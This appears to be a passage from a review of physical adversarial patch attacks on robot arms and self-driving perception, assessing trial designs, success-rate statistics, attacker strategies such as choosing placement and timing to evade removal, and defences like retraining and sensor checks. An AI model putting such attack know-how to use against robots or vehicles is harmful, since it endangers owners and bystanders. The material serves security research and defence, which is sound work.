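The robot usually recovered from a brief attack, so the closed loop does correct errors. But after an attack lasting five chunks, which is only two seconds, it finished little more than a third of its tasks. Errors of the same size that were unrelated to the scene did far less harm, even when they all pointed the same way. The computed patch evidently led the arm into positions that were harder to recover from, though the study doesn't identify why.

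No object left the workspace, and every failed run ended because the robot ran out of time, so some might have succeeded with a longer time limit. The original OpenVLA did worse, and after five chunks' worth of time it recovered in 3% of runs with the computed patch and 42% with the random one.

A robot arm therefore doesn't fit either of the road-sign cases. The attacker usually has to fool more than one frame, but not every frame. Fooling the camera for a second or two at a vulnerable stage of the task may be enough, and a patch on a table in front of a fixed camera can easily do that.

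The speed of a defence matters for the same reason. Wu and colleagues retrained the model to act correctly with a patch in view and switched to the retrained version partway through an attack. On the long tasks, switching after one chunk raised the success rate from 7.7% to 47.4%, but switching after five raised it only to 20.5%. Two other ways of training on attacked images gave similar results, so the delay made more difference than the choice of training method. The team chose when to switch, whereas a working robot would first have to detect the attack.

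## How far the trials on real robots can be trusted

Wu and colleagues worked in a simulator, so they could remove their patch after exactly one, two or five action chunks. Trials on real robots are slower and less controlled. Most teams run them to show that an attack can work outside the simulator, which requires much less evidence than measuring how much angle, distance or light limits the attack.

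### What a trial would need

To measure how much tilting a print weakens the attack, a team first needs the robot's success rate with no print, because robot arms often fail even when nothing is attacking them. It also needs an unoptimised control, such as a random pattern of the same size on the same paper in the same place. It then has to tilt both prints through a stated set of angles while keeping the distance, lighting and task the same.

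Testing two prints at five angles, with 50 runs for each combination and 50 more without a print, would take 550 runs. At two minutes a run, including putting the objects back, that is about 18 hours. Moving the camera or the lamp instead changes the whole image, so the team would need a separate baseline of 50 runs without a print at each of the five settings, which brings the total to 750 runs and 25 hours.

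The order of the runs matters too. If all the unattacked runs come first, a change caused by a nudged camera or the setting sun can look like an effect of the attack. Mixing attacked and unattacked runs avoids this.

The team also has to publish the angles at which the attack failed. Defenders most want to know these angles, but reporting them does little to help a paper that presents a new attack. The test of published attacks on four commercial cars is a good example because it reported every failed combination.

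### The 2024 trial

The 2024 study by Wang and colleagues, one of the first to attack VLAs with patches, used a UR10e arm with a single fixed webcam for its real-robot trials. The team describes 100 trials of grasping, placing and manipulating objects. The supplement lists four instructions: put a carrot on a plate, put corn on a plate, put a carrot into a bowl, and turn a pot upright. The arm failed in about 43% of trials with the patch in view.

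It is unclear how much of that 43% failure rate the patch caused. According to the supplement, Wang and colleagues only considered tasks at which the robot "operates successfully". This avoids blaming the patch for tasks the robot can't do, but it doesn't show how often the robot succeeds without the patch. An arm that succeeds 80% of the time has about a 50% chance of succeeding in three practice runs in a row, which would make it look reliable. If the UR10e normally failed 20% of the time, the patch added 23 percentage points to its failure rate. The team tested random noise only in the simulator, so some of that increase may come from the clutter any patch would add to the scene.

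The study's robustness tests check whether standard image filters can remove the patch's effect. The team compressed the pictures, added noise, blurred them with windows 3 to 9 pixels wide, and cut the colour depth from 8 bits to between 6 and 3. The attack survived most of this, which is useful to know for anyone considering such a filter as a defence. The tests didn't vary the lighting or the camera angle, so they don't show how physical conditions limit the attack either.

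The team's account of failed attacks also covers only attacks on movements that the task hardly needs, and its example comes from the simulator. On the real arm, the robot completed its task in more than half of the trials despite the patch, and the paper doesn't break these failed attacks down by task or suggest a cause. The printed patch may have been too small in the camera image or badly lit, or the arm may have corrected itself. These failures could have revealed more about the attack's practical limits than the successes did.

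To its credit, the team published some weak results. When it pasted its patches into images for LLaRA, a different robot model, the failure rate rose by at most 6 to 15 percentage points, depending on task difficulty.

### The bottle and tiger trial

The 2026 trial by Wang and colleagues is better because it includes the rates without an attack and has 50 runs per condition on each of two tasks.

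In every trial the paper reports, the 18 cm square was on a rigid support and roughly faced the overhead camera. The paper doesn't give the camera's height or the light level. More runs of the same trial wouldn't have shown whether the print would still work at a tilt of 45° or from twice as far away.

The real trial also differs from the simulated attack. In the simulator, the attacker watches up to the first 40 frames of a run, computes a patch from them, and applies it to the rest of the same run. The computation took 47 to 53 seconds on a fast processor, and printing takes longer. The printed patch in the real trial, which was mounted on a fixed support, must have been computed from earlier pictures, but the team doesn't report which ones or how closely they matched the scenes in the trial.

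The paper's account of when the attack fails also comes from the simulator. The attack was weaker when the attacker had seen only ten frames, and on short tasks that gave the arm few chances to go wrong. Compressing or blurring the images lowered the arm's average failure rate only from 81% to about 80%. The paper doesn't explain why the real arm completed the task in ten of its 100 attacked runs.

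One simulator result shows why papers should always report the failure rate without an attack. In the 2026 study, OpenVLA failed in 12% of runs on long tasks when attacked with a patch that an older method had computed from ten frames. In the 2024 study, the same kind of model failed in 46.3% of runs on those tasks with no patch. The patch is very unlikely to have helped the robot that much. The 2026 team may have counted only runs that the robot could complete without the patch, but its definition of attack success doesn't include this condition, and its results table has no row for unattacked runs.

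### What the numbers of runs allow

A 95% interval gives the range of true success rates that are reasonably compatible with a result. If the true rate were at the lower end, the robot would have only a 2.5% chance of succeeding at least as often as it did, and at the upper end it would have the same chance of succeeding no more often than it did.

| Condition | Successful runs | Success rate | 95% interval |
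|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle, no square | 36 of 50 | 72% | 58–84% |
| Bottle, with square | 6 of 50 | 12% | 5–24% |
| Tiger, no square | 29 of 50 | 58% | 43–72% |
| Tiger, with square | 4 of 50 | 8% | 2–19% |

The intervals with and without the square are far apart, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the falls. For the size of a fall, a common approximation is

margin = 1.96 × √[ p₁(1 − p₁) ÷ n + p₂(1 − p₂) ÷ n ]

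where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates and n is the number of runs in each condition. For the bottle this gives 60 ± 15 points, and for the tiger 50 ± 16. The data therefore can't show whether the square harmed one task more than the other. With ten runs per condition instead of 50, the bottle's margin would be about 34 points.

Fifty runs would also have been enough for a useful control with a random square. If that square had lowered the bottle success rate by 30 points, to 42%, the computed colours would have accounted for the other 30 points, with a margin of error of about 16 points. The team could therefore still have distinguished the two squares' effects.

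These margins account only for chance variation between runs. All the attacked runs took place in one laboratory with one type of robot, and apparently with the square mounted in the same way. A print from another printer, or the same print in another room, might give a rate well outside the interval. The 2024 trial has the same limitation. If all 100 of its runs were attacked, the interval for its 43% failure rate is 33–53%, which doesn't include uncertainty about the failure rate without an attack.

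#### Three failures in three runs

If a robot fails with probability x in each run, it fails three times in a row with probability x³. Setting x³ to 0.025 gives x = 0.29. Three failures in three runs are therefore compatible with any true failure rate above about 29%, so the robot might still succeed in most runs.

This applies to the claim by Lu and colleagues that their UPA-RFAS patch works wherever it is placed. They report running trials across three tasks "3 times", which could also mean three runs of each task. Nine failures in nine runs would raise the lower limit on the failure rate to 66%, much better evidence that the robot fails often with the patch present. It still wouldn't show that position makes no difference, because each position would have only a few runs. Even without a patch, an arm that fails 42% of the time, as the one with the toy tiger did, would fail all of a set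 of three runs about 7% of the time.

### What averages hide

A single success rate averaged over many views or positions may not describe the result at any of them. In an extreme case from *TAPDreamer*, the patch that Lu and colleagues computed for one corner stopped the robot completely there but did little in the other three. The robot's average success rate over the four corners was 71%, which would suggest a mild attack that works about equally well in every corner. Testing only one corner would also have been misleading, since the patch would have seemed either highly effective or nearly useless depending on the corner chosen.

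Averages over tasks can mislead in the same way. In the simulated tabletop tests by Liu and colleagues, the robot model Cosmos Policy averaged a 41.25% success rate when the computed patch was next to the object, but its success rate ranged from 8% in one group of tasks to 82% in another.

A defender of a fixed robot should look at the worst case, because an attacker who can choose and test the spot will use the one where the attack works best. For a robot that passes a print at random angles, an average is more useful, but it should weight each angle by how often the robot sees the print from it, since steep angles are common for some robots and rare for others.

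Reporting each view separately takes many more runs. If a team divides 50 runs among ten angles, each angle gets five, and even five failures in five runs are compatible with a true failure rate as low as 48%. The worst result among the ten angles will also tend to exaggerate the danger, because it is partly due to chance.

### Patches that nobody printed

Simulated trials could fill some of the gaps in the real ones, but many simulations leave out the physical limits in question. In the 2024 study, the team varied the patch's tilt and rotation while computing it. For the tests, they pasted it untransformed at the same position in every image to make the results reproducible, so they never checked the tolerance to tilt that they had tried to build in.

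A pasted patch is unaffected by light, printing or blocking, and it is often large. The patches in that study covered 5% of the model's image, or about 50 by 50 pixels. To look that big to the example camera, an 18 cm print would have to face the lens from 59 cm away. At 1 m, a print would need to be 31 cm wide.

It is realistic to assume that a print stays at the same position in the image if the camera is fixed and the print is on a rigid mount, but not if the camera is on the robot's wrist, unless the print is attached to the gripper.

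Like the 2024 study, Lu and colleagues use "physical" for patches computed on real-world footage but tested in the simulator. In one comparison, a version of OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 5.75% of runs with their "simulated" patch and 40.25% with their "physical" one. They suggest that real robots are harder to attack partly because smooth motion and spare mechanical freedom can make up for bad decisions. That may be true, but it can't explain this gap, because both results came from the simulator. Their other explanation, that real footage is more cluttered and blurred, could explain it.

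*PASA-KV* (2026), a study of attacks on world action models, used a real arm but added the patch digitally. The team ran FastWAM on an AgileX Piper arm with a head camera and a wrist camera. Each time the model planned its next movements, they overlaid the patch on the head camera's image and left the wrist camera's image unchanged. This tests whether a real arm can recover from misread images, which a simulator may get wrong, but it does not test the effects of printing, lighting or viewing angle. The team reported that the arm failed all ten runs of a drawer task without any attack, so they made no attack comparison for that task.

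### The trials compared

The table lists the main trials on real arms and small robots, along with the pasted patch on the Piper arm. It leaves out the road tests with cars.

| Trial | Carrier | Cameras | Runs per condition | Conditions varied | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, 2024 | Patch | One, fixed at shoulder height | About 100 in all | Task | Unattacked rate not reported |
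| Wang and colleagues, 2026 | 18 cm printed square | One, fixed overhead | 50 | Task | No square |
| Liu and colleagues | Two printed patches | In supplement only | In supplement only | In supplement only | In supplement only |
| Lu and colleagues, UPA-RFAS | Patch | Not reported | 3 | Task and position, no separate rates | Unattacked runs, rate not reported |
| Han and colleagues | Printed patch | One view | Not reported | Patch present or absent | Same arm with the patch removed |
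| Lee and colleagues | Patterned object | Wrist | 30 | Partial blocking, movement, light | Same object in full view and at rest |
| Chen and colleagues | Textured objects | One | 100 per task | Position | Flat patches, with and without EOT |
| Yang and colleagues | 3D-printed sphere | Several | Not reported | Task and model | No sphere |
| Burbano and colleagues | Written sign | On a small car | Photographs, not runs | Light and position; no separate rates for light | No sign |
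| *Phantom Menace* | Light, sound and radio interference | Table and gripper | 10 | Type of interference and model | No interference |
| *PASA-KV* | Pasted patch | Head and wrist | 10 | Task and patch version | No patch |

Most of the comparisons are with the same robot left alone, and none of those listed uses a random print or a plain object of the same size. The trials therefore support the claim that putting these things in front of a robot makes it fail, but they are much weaker evidence that the computed pattern causes the failure. Chen and colleagues come closest to testing the pattern itself, because the gap between their texture and their flat patches depended partly on the design, though the patches also differed in shape and position.

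Han and colleagues offer a different kind of evidence, because their arm stopped each time they showed it the patch and resumed when they took the patch away. Chance or a drifting camera is unlikely to explain that pattern, even without many runs. They did the equivalent test with an ordinary picture only in simulation, so any unfamiliar print might also have stopped the real arm. That is less likely because the arm stopped in the way the attackers had chosen, instead of simply failing.

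The trial by Lee and colleagues is the most informative about these limits because it gives separate failure rates for an object that is 40–70% hidden and for one that moves. But 30 runs per condition are too few to measure a difference of 10 or 15 percentage points well. None of the trials in the table tested a print at a series of measured angles or under a lamp set to a series of measured levels. Schack and colleagues did test printed patches at a series of measured light levels, but on an object detector with no robot attached.

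## The argument that practical limits make these attacks a small risk

Distance, tilt, poor light and bad placement weaken physical visual attacks, and some researchers have concluded from this that the risk is small. The full argument has four premises.

1. A physical attack works only in a limited range of conditions.
2. An attacker cannot keep the robot within that range.
3. Nobody can widen the range cheaply.
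4. An attack that fails in most conditions does little expected harm.

Lu and colleagues made most of this argument in 2017. They found that altered stop signs fooled a detector only in carefully chosen situations, and concluded that people "might not need to worry about it in many real circumstances". They left the third premise open because they didn't know whether a better method would produce signs that worked from most views.

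### How limited the conditions are

The best evidence that these attacks work only in a narrow range of conditions comes from tests on the four commercial cars, where 28 of 30 combinations of attack, sign and car failed. Wang and colleagues, who ran the tests, conclude that existing attacks for hiding signs are unlikely to directly affect commercial systems in general. On simulated robot arms, Liu and colleagues found that their patch did far less harm when it was elsewhere on the table than when it was under the object.

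*Adversarial Machine Learning for Social Good* (2023) gives two more general reasons to expect attacks to work poorly outside the laboratory. Researchers usually assume full access to the model, and they mostly attack it on its own, whereas real products put it inside a larger system. The paper also criticises researchers for keeping their changes invisible, but that point favours real attackers, who can use a pattern as conspicuous as the setting allows.

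The largest trial on a real arm is evidence against this argument. In *VLAGuard*, Yin and Zhang (2026) ran a PiPER arm 2,000 times on five tasks, including opening a drawer, pouring liquid and stacking cubes. The arm used one fixed camera and one on its wrist. The team randomised the viewing set-up, the distance from object to camera, the target's position and the clutter around it. A printed patch cut the arm's success rate from 71.6% to 23.0%. With 500 runs in each condition, chance could account for only about 5 points of that 49-point drop.

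That result shows that a printed patch can work from more than one exact view. It doesn't show how wide the range is, because the paper reports neither the spread of views nor separate results for each. The real trial also didn't include a random print for comparison. In the team's simulations, random colours alone raised OpenVLA's failure rate from 23% to 50%, so clutter may have caused a good part of the drop in the real trial.

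The car test also shows that the range is hard to predict. The attack by Eykholt and colleagues fooled other detectors only 18.9% of the time in its original paper, but one version of it hid the stop sign from one car on every pass. FTE, with a reported rate of 89.8%, never worked on any of the four cars. Without testing on the right car, an attacker is mostly guessing whether an attack will work, and an owner who assumes that a published weakness doesn't affect their car is mostly guessing too.

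### Whether the robot stays within range

The second premise is strongest for cars. A car approaches a sign from far away, so its distance and viewing angle keep changing. The attacker does not control the car's speed, its lane or the weather.

*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, regards physical attacks as far more realistic than edits to a digital image, because adversaries usually have access to objects in the world. Wong and colleagues likewise assume that a self-driving car will come to a public place where the attacker can put a print on the road, a sign or a building. But an attacker with access to an object still doesn't control the camera that views it, and how much that camera moves depends on the robot.

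In a factory cell, the camera may be fixed to a bracket while the lamps stay on and the arm repeats one task. A printed pattern that works on the first cycle will probably work on the next thousand, as long as nobody moves it. With a 30-second cycle, an attacker gets 500 tries in just over four hours. The argument's second premise is false here, and the owner relies on the fence and the staff for protection.

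A home robot fits the premise much better. Its camera moves from room to room, the daylight changes, and people move the furniture. If the robot passes a certain shelf ten times a day, 500 passes take about seven weeks, and few of them will repeat the same view in the same light. Some views do recur, though, because the robot has to line up with its charging dock in much the same way every night, and a wrist camera always ends up close to whatever the gripper is about to pick up. A print near the dock would be seen under conditions more like the factory's.

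### What it costs to widen the range

Someone defending the third premise can cite the attacker's limited information as well as the limits of printing and geometry. An attacker who wants a pattern that works from many views needs a model to compute it on, pictures of the site, and some way to check the result. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) compared research on six kinds of attack with survey answers from 271 people who work with AI in industry. They found that researchers often assume the attacker has information that is rarely available in practice, but also that all six kinds of attack apply to some real systems. The survey covers AI security as a whole, so it provides little evidence about robots in particular.

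With recent designs, an attacker needs less information. Wang and colleagues, who ran the bottle trial, compute a patch from only the opening frames of a run. Han and colleagues compute a single patch over many different scenes, and one version of their method uses only the actions the model outputs. That version still needs 200,000 queries, which would take 11 hours at five queries a second. An attacker could easily run them on a rented copy of the model, but it would be hard to do so unnoticed on somebody else's robot.

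Liu and colleagues' patch could be reused without further computation. They adjusted it 8,000 times using FastWAM and one group of tasks, then tested it unchanged on a different model, Cosmos Policy, and a separate group of tasks. It cut success from 100% to 8%, while a random patch in the same place had no effect.

These methods mostly make a pattern work on more models, tasks and scenes, and do much less to make it work from more angles and distances. Yin and Zhang computed their patch for sizes from 0.85 to 1.15 times the original, which corresponds to viewing distances of about 0.87 to 1.18 m for a print designed to be seen from 1 m. They also rotated it by up to 30° in its own plane, which isn't the same as tilting it away from the camera. So far, attacks that cope with steep angles have needed something other than a flat print, such as the textured objects tested by Chen and colleagues,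 which the attacker has to make and get into the robot's task.

So the third premise is out of date about the attacker's knowledge of the model and task, but still partly holds for geometry. Keeping the model secret is a weaker defense than a steep camera angle.

### What an attack that usually fails can do

The last premise sounds like common sense, but it leaves out repetition. If an attack has a chance p of working on each pass, and the passes are independent, then over n passes

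chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an attack has an independent 0.5% chance of working on each pass, the chance that it works at least once in 500 passes is 1 − 0.995⁵⁰⁰, or about 92%. If the robot never gets the view the attack needs at a site, the chance there is zero however often it passes. A reported average of 0.5% is compatible with either case, because it may combine sites where the attack often works with sites where it can't.

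| How an average of 0.5% is spread over sites | Chance of at least one success in 500 passes at a randomly chosen site | Average successes per site |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% per pass at every site | 92% | 2.5 |
| 5% per pass at one site in ten, zero elsewhere | 10% | 2.5 |
| 100% per pass at one site in 200, zero elsewhere | 0.5% | 2.5 |

The average number of successes is the same in every row, so a company with thousands of robots, or its insurer, faces about the same total whichever row applies. But the owner of one robot needs to know which kind of site they have.

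The results for the commercial cars were much closer to the bottom row than the top one. In each of the 30 combinations, the attack worked on all three passes or on none. If every pass had the same independent 6.7% chance of success, the attack would work on all three passes in about one of every 3,400 combinations. The team saw this in two of 30. Multiplying an average success rate by a number of passes would therefore badly misjudge the risk to any one of those cars.

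#### Severity

Low success rates are reassuring only for robots that can't do much damage in one mistake, because expected harm is the number of successes multiplied by the cost of each. An attack that makes an arm drop a $2 bottle in 60% of 500 runs would cause a loss of $600. An attack that works only 0.5% of the time but causes a $10,000 collision would cost $25,000 on average over 500 runs.

In a test described in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm, researchers put a small sticker on a 35 mph speed limit sign. The camera in two 2016 Tesla models read the sign as 85 mph, and both cars sped up by 50 mph. On a public road, a single successful attack like this could kill someone.

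#### Choosing the time and place

An attack's average success rate over all conditions includes many conditions that an attacker would avoid. For example, a print might work only in light that occurs one hour in ten, and only from a view that the robot has on one pass in twenty. If the attacker puts it out at random times, it has a 0.5% chance of working on each pass, and the attacker needs 139 passes for an even chance of at least one success. Putting it out only in the right light raises the chance to 5% per pass and cuts the number of passes needed to 14. If the attacker can also find a spot that the robot always sees from the right angle, the print will work on nearly every pass.

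These attacks require knowledge of how the robot behaves, which the attacker may not have. Someone who works beside the robot can learn this by watching it for a week, but a visitor has to guess and gets only one attempt.

#### Being found out

Waiting for a rare success also gives other people time to notice the print. If someone removes it with chance q after each failed pass, then

chance of success before removal = p ÷ [1 − (1 − p)(1 − q)]

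With p at 0.5% and a 1% chance of removal, the attacker's chance of success falls from 92% to 33%, even if the robot keeps passing indefinitely. A 5% chance of removal cuts it to 9%. Discovery is much less likely to stop an attacker who has chosen the moment well. With p at 5%, the attacker's chance of success is 84% if the chance of removal is 1%, and 51% if it is 5%.

*Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* (2019) observes that staying unnoticed limits the size of a pattern, but not necessarily its shape or location. A small print has to be close to the camera, so avoiding suspicion also narrows the range of distances at which an attack can work. A patterned tablecloth largely avoids this limit because a large one does not look suspicious.

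An attack that fails on one pass rarely raises an alarm, because the robot keeps working normally and the only evidence is a piece of printed paper. The attacker can then try again. The fourth premise therefore holds where a mistake would do little harm and people inspect the site often, but not for a robot that can do serious damage and passes the same unwatched spot all day.

### Using the limits as defences

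If bad viewing conditions weaken an attack, a defender could try to create them on purpose. The measured results are mixed.

#### More cameras, or moving ones

A clean second view can help a lot, as it did for Pi0.5 in the simulated tablecloth test. But the PiPER arm also had two cameras, and its success rate still fell to 23%. An extra camera helps only if the attacker's print is out of its view and the model can act on the view that remains. Yin and Zhang suggest comparing the robot's intended actions with images from fixed overhead cameras, but they haven't tested this.

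Moving the camera between runs might stop a patch designed for one angle from working. In Chen and colleagues' simulations, though, a flat patch still made the robot fail about two-thirds of the time after the camera angle changed, which would make the robot useless in practice. Moving the camera can also make a model perform worse if it learned its task from one viewpoint, so the defence may make the robot less reliable on every run, even when there is no attack.

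#### Other sensors and checks before acting

A check is most useful when it relies on something a printed image can't change, such as GPS. In two of the driving programs that Wong and colleagues tested in simulation, TCP and NEAT, a GPS rule overrode misleading steering. When the team switched the rule off in TCP, a steering patch pushed the car out of its lane. In NEAT, the car stayed on course even without the rule, probably because of its steering controller. They calculate that the rule makes steering attacks on TCP impossible in at least 30% of the locations in the simulated town.

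The rule did not protect against attacks that made the car brake, because a GPS point shows the direction of the road but not whether the car should keep moving. Patches designed to stop the car worked on all three programs the team tested. With TCP, the attack succeeded in each of three trials, though only after the team adjusted the colours for the simulator's light.

Many safety checks share this gap because a cautious robot stops when it is uncertain. An unnecessary stop usually delays a robot arm by a few minutes, but it can cause a crash if a car stops on a fast road. A thief may also want a delivery robot to stop.

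Wang and colleagues point out that if a car remembers the signs it has seen, a defence against hidden signs has to work at only one of the moments when the car could store the sign, while a defence against false signs has to work at all of them.

#### Controlling who can place things

Clearing away unfamiliar objects removes the source of the attack, but it works better against weak prints than strong ones. If staff clear the table after every 50 passes, a print with a 0.5% chance of working per pass has a 22% chance of working before they remove it, compared with 92% if it stays there for 500 passes. A print that works nearly every time will probably succeed before the first inspection. In a factory cell, where the strongest placements are possible, staff therefore need to check the table before the robot starts, rather than at the end of the shift.

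That is easy inside a fenced area but nearly impossible on a public street, where the attacker in Wong and colleagues' study puts up the print.

#### Retraining for comparison

Retraining has a better reported result on a real arm than any of these measures. Yin and Zhang trained the image-processing part of the model to keep its attention on the gripper and the object when a patch was in view. This raised the PiPER arm's success rate under attack from 23.0% to 67.4%, recovering nine-tenths of the drop caused by the attack. An older retraining method reached 40.6%. The new method adds no computation while the robot runs.

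In simulation, the retrained OpenVLA failed in 25.9% of runs when the attacker recomputed the patch with full access to the retrained model. The original model failed in 23.2% of runs with no attack. The older method did much worse against new patches, with failure rates of 67% under the kind of attack it had trained on and 97% under Yin and Zhang's own. The new method may also fail against an attack designed specifically to get around it. It can't help when the arm completely hides the object from the camera, which Yin and Zhang list among its remaining failures.

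### Limits that nobody designed

Most of these practical limits are accidental, which is a good reason not to count on them. A low-resolution camera may protect a robot from patches, but it wasn't chosen for that purpose, and whoever replaces it probably won't think about patches.

Part of Lu and colleagues' argument in 2017 was that because a camera has a fixed resolution, an altered sign would fool it only from a certain distance. But that limit changes with resolution. A model that takes images with twice the resolution in each dimension, through the same lens, gets as many pixels from a print at 2 m as the old model got at 1 m. The print at 2 m still fills the same share of the image as before, so the attack's range may not grow by a full metre, but fine patterns that used to blur away will now survive.

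Software changes can also remove a limit without anyone noticing. Iranmanesh and Liu's household robot became vulnerable to stickers with writing on them only when they added a component that responds to text. The GPS rule in the driving programs is meant to correct navigation errors, but it has also caused errors in ordinary driving. A developer could reasonably delete it for that reason, without knowing that it also kept patches from steering the car.

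New equipment can just as easily make attacks harder, because a pattern tuned to the old model may do nothing to the new one. The owner won't know whether attacks have become easier or harder without testing. The test can be small, since Wang and colleagues needed only a little over two hours per car to drive past 14 signs three times each. Repeating a similar test after every major update would let the owner check whether an accidental limit still holds, at least against known attacks.

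### Attacks outside research

Nobody seems to have documented a criminal using a computed patch or texture against a robot. If these attacks were both easy and useful, someone should have used one by now. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) cites a study by Apruzzese and colleagues whose message is that "real attackers don't compute gradients". A gradient measures how a model's output would change with each pixel. The team could not identify any real attacker who had used one.

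Several apparent exceptions in the AI Incident Database are research. *Incident 159* covers a 2019 study in which Tencent's Keen Security Lab fooled Tesla's lane recognition. Tesla questioned whether the attack was practical, and the database's editors later downgraded the entry from an incident to an "issue". The speed limit sticker was also a test. Another entry describes a way to fool image classifiers with projected light, which, according to the entry, won't work in all situations.

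The clearest use of these attacks outside research is military. Chapple reported in *Zebra Trucks* (Radio Free Europe, June 2026) that Russian forces were painting bold stripes on vehicles to confuse the AI in Ukrainian drones. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace and AI expert at the University of Texas at Austin, told Chapple that the paint makes a truck look different from the pictures the AI was trained on. Humphreys expects any one paint job to work only briefly, presumably because the drones' makers can add striped trucks to their training pictures.

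No published figures show whether the stripes work. Novak (2026), in *Ovako odsad izgledaju ruska vojna vozila*, an article in the Croatian newspaper *Jutarnji list*, notes that many people doubt it because human operators still take part in the key decisions. But the case does show the conditions under which people attempt such an attack. The Russian crews have a strong motive and can paint the whole vehicle, so the drone's viewing angle matters less. They also don't need to hide the pattern from passers-by, and apparently don't need gradients to design it.

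Most people who want to harm a robot's owner have easier options than a visual attack. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) notes that attackers in general have methods other than adversarial examples. Someone who can reach a robot's table can often unplug the robot. The lack of recorded attacks may therefore reflect a lack of motive more than an inability to carry them out, and motives could change as robots take over work worth disrupting.

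Some attacks may also have gone unrecognised. The arm in the toy-tiger trial failed 42% of the time even without an attack, so an owner would have little reason to blame a few extra failures on a poster. If people recognised and reported one attack in a hundred, there would be a 37% chance of no reports after 100 attacks and about a 5% chance after 300. The lack of reports is therefore good evidence that there haven't been thousands of attacks, but there could still have been a few dozen.
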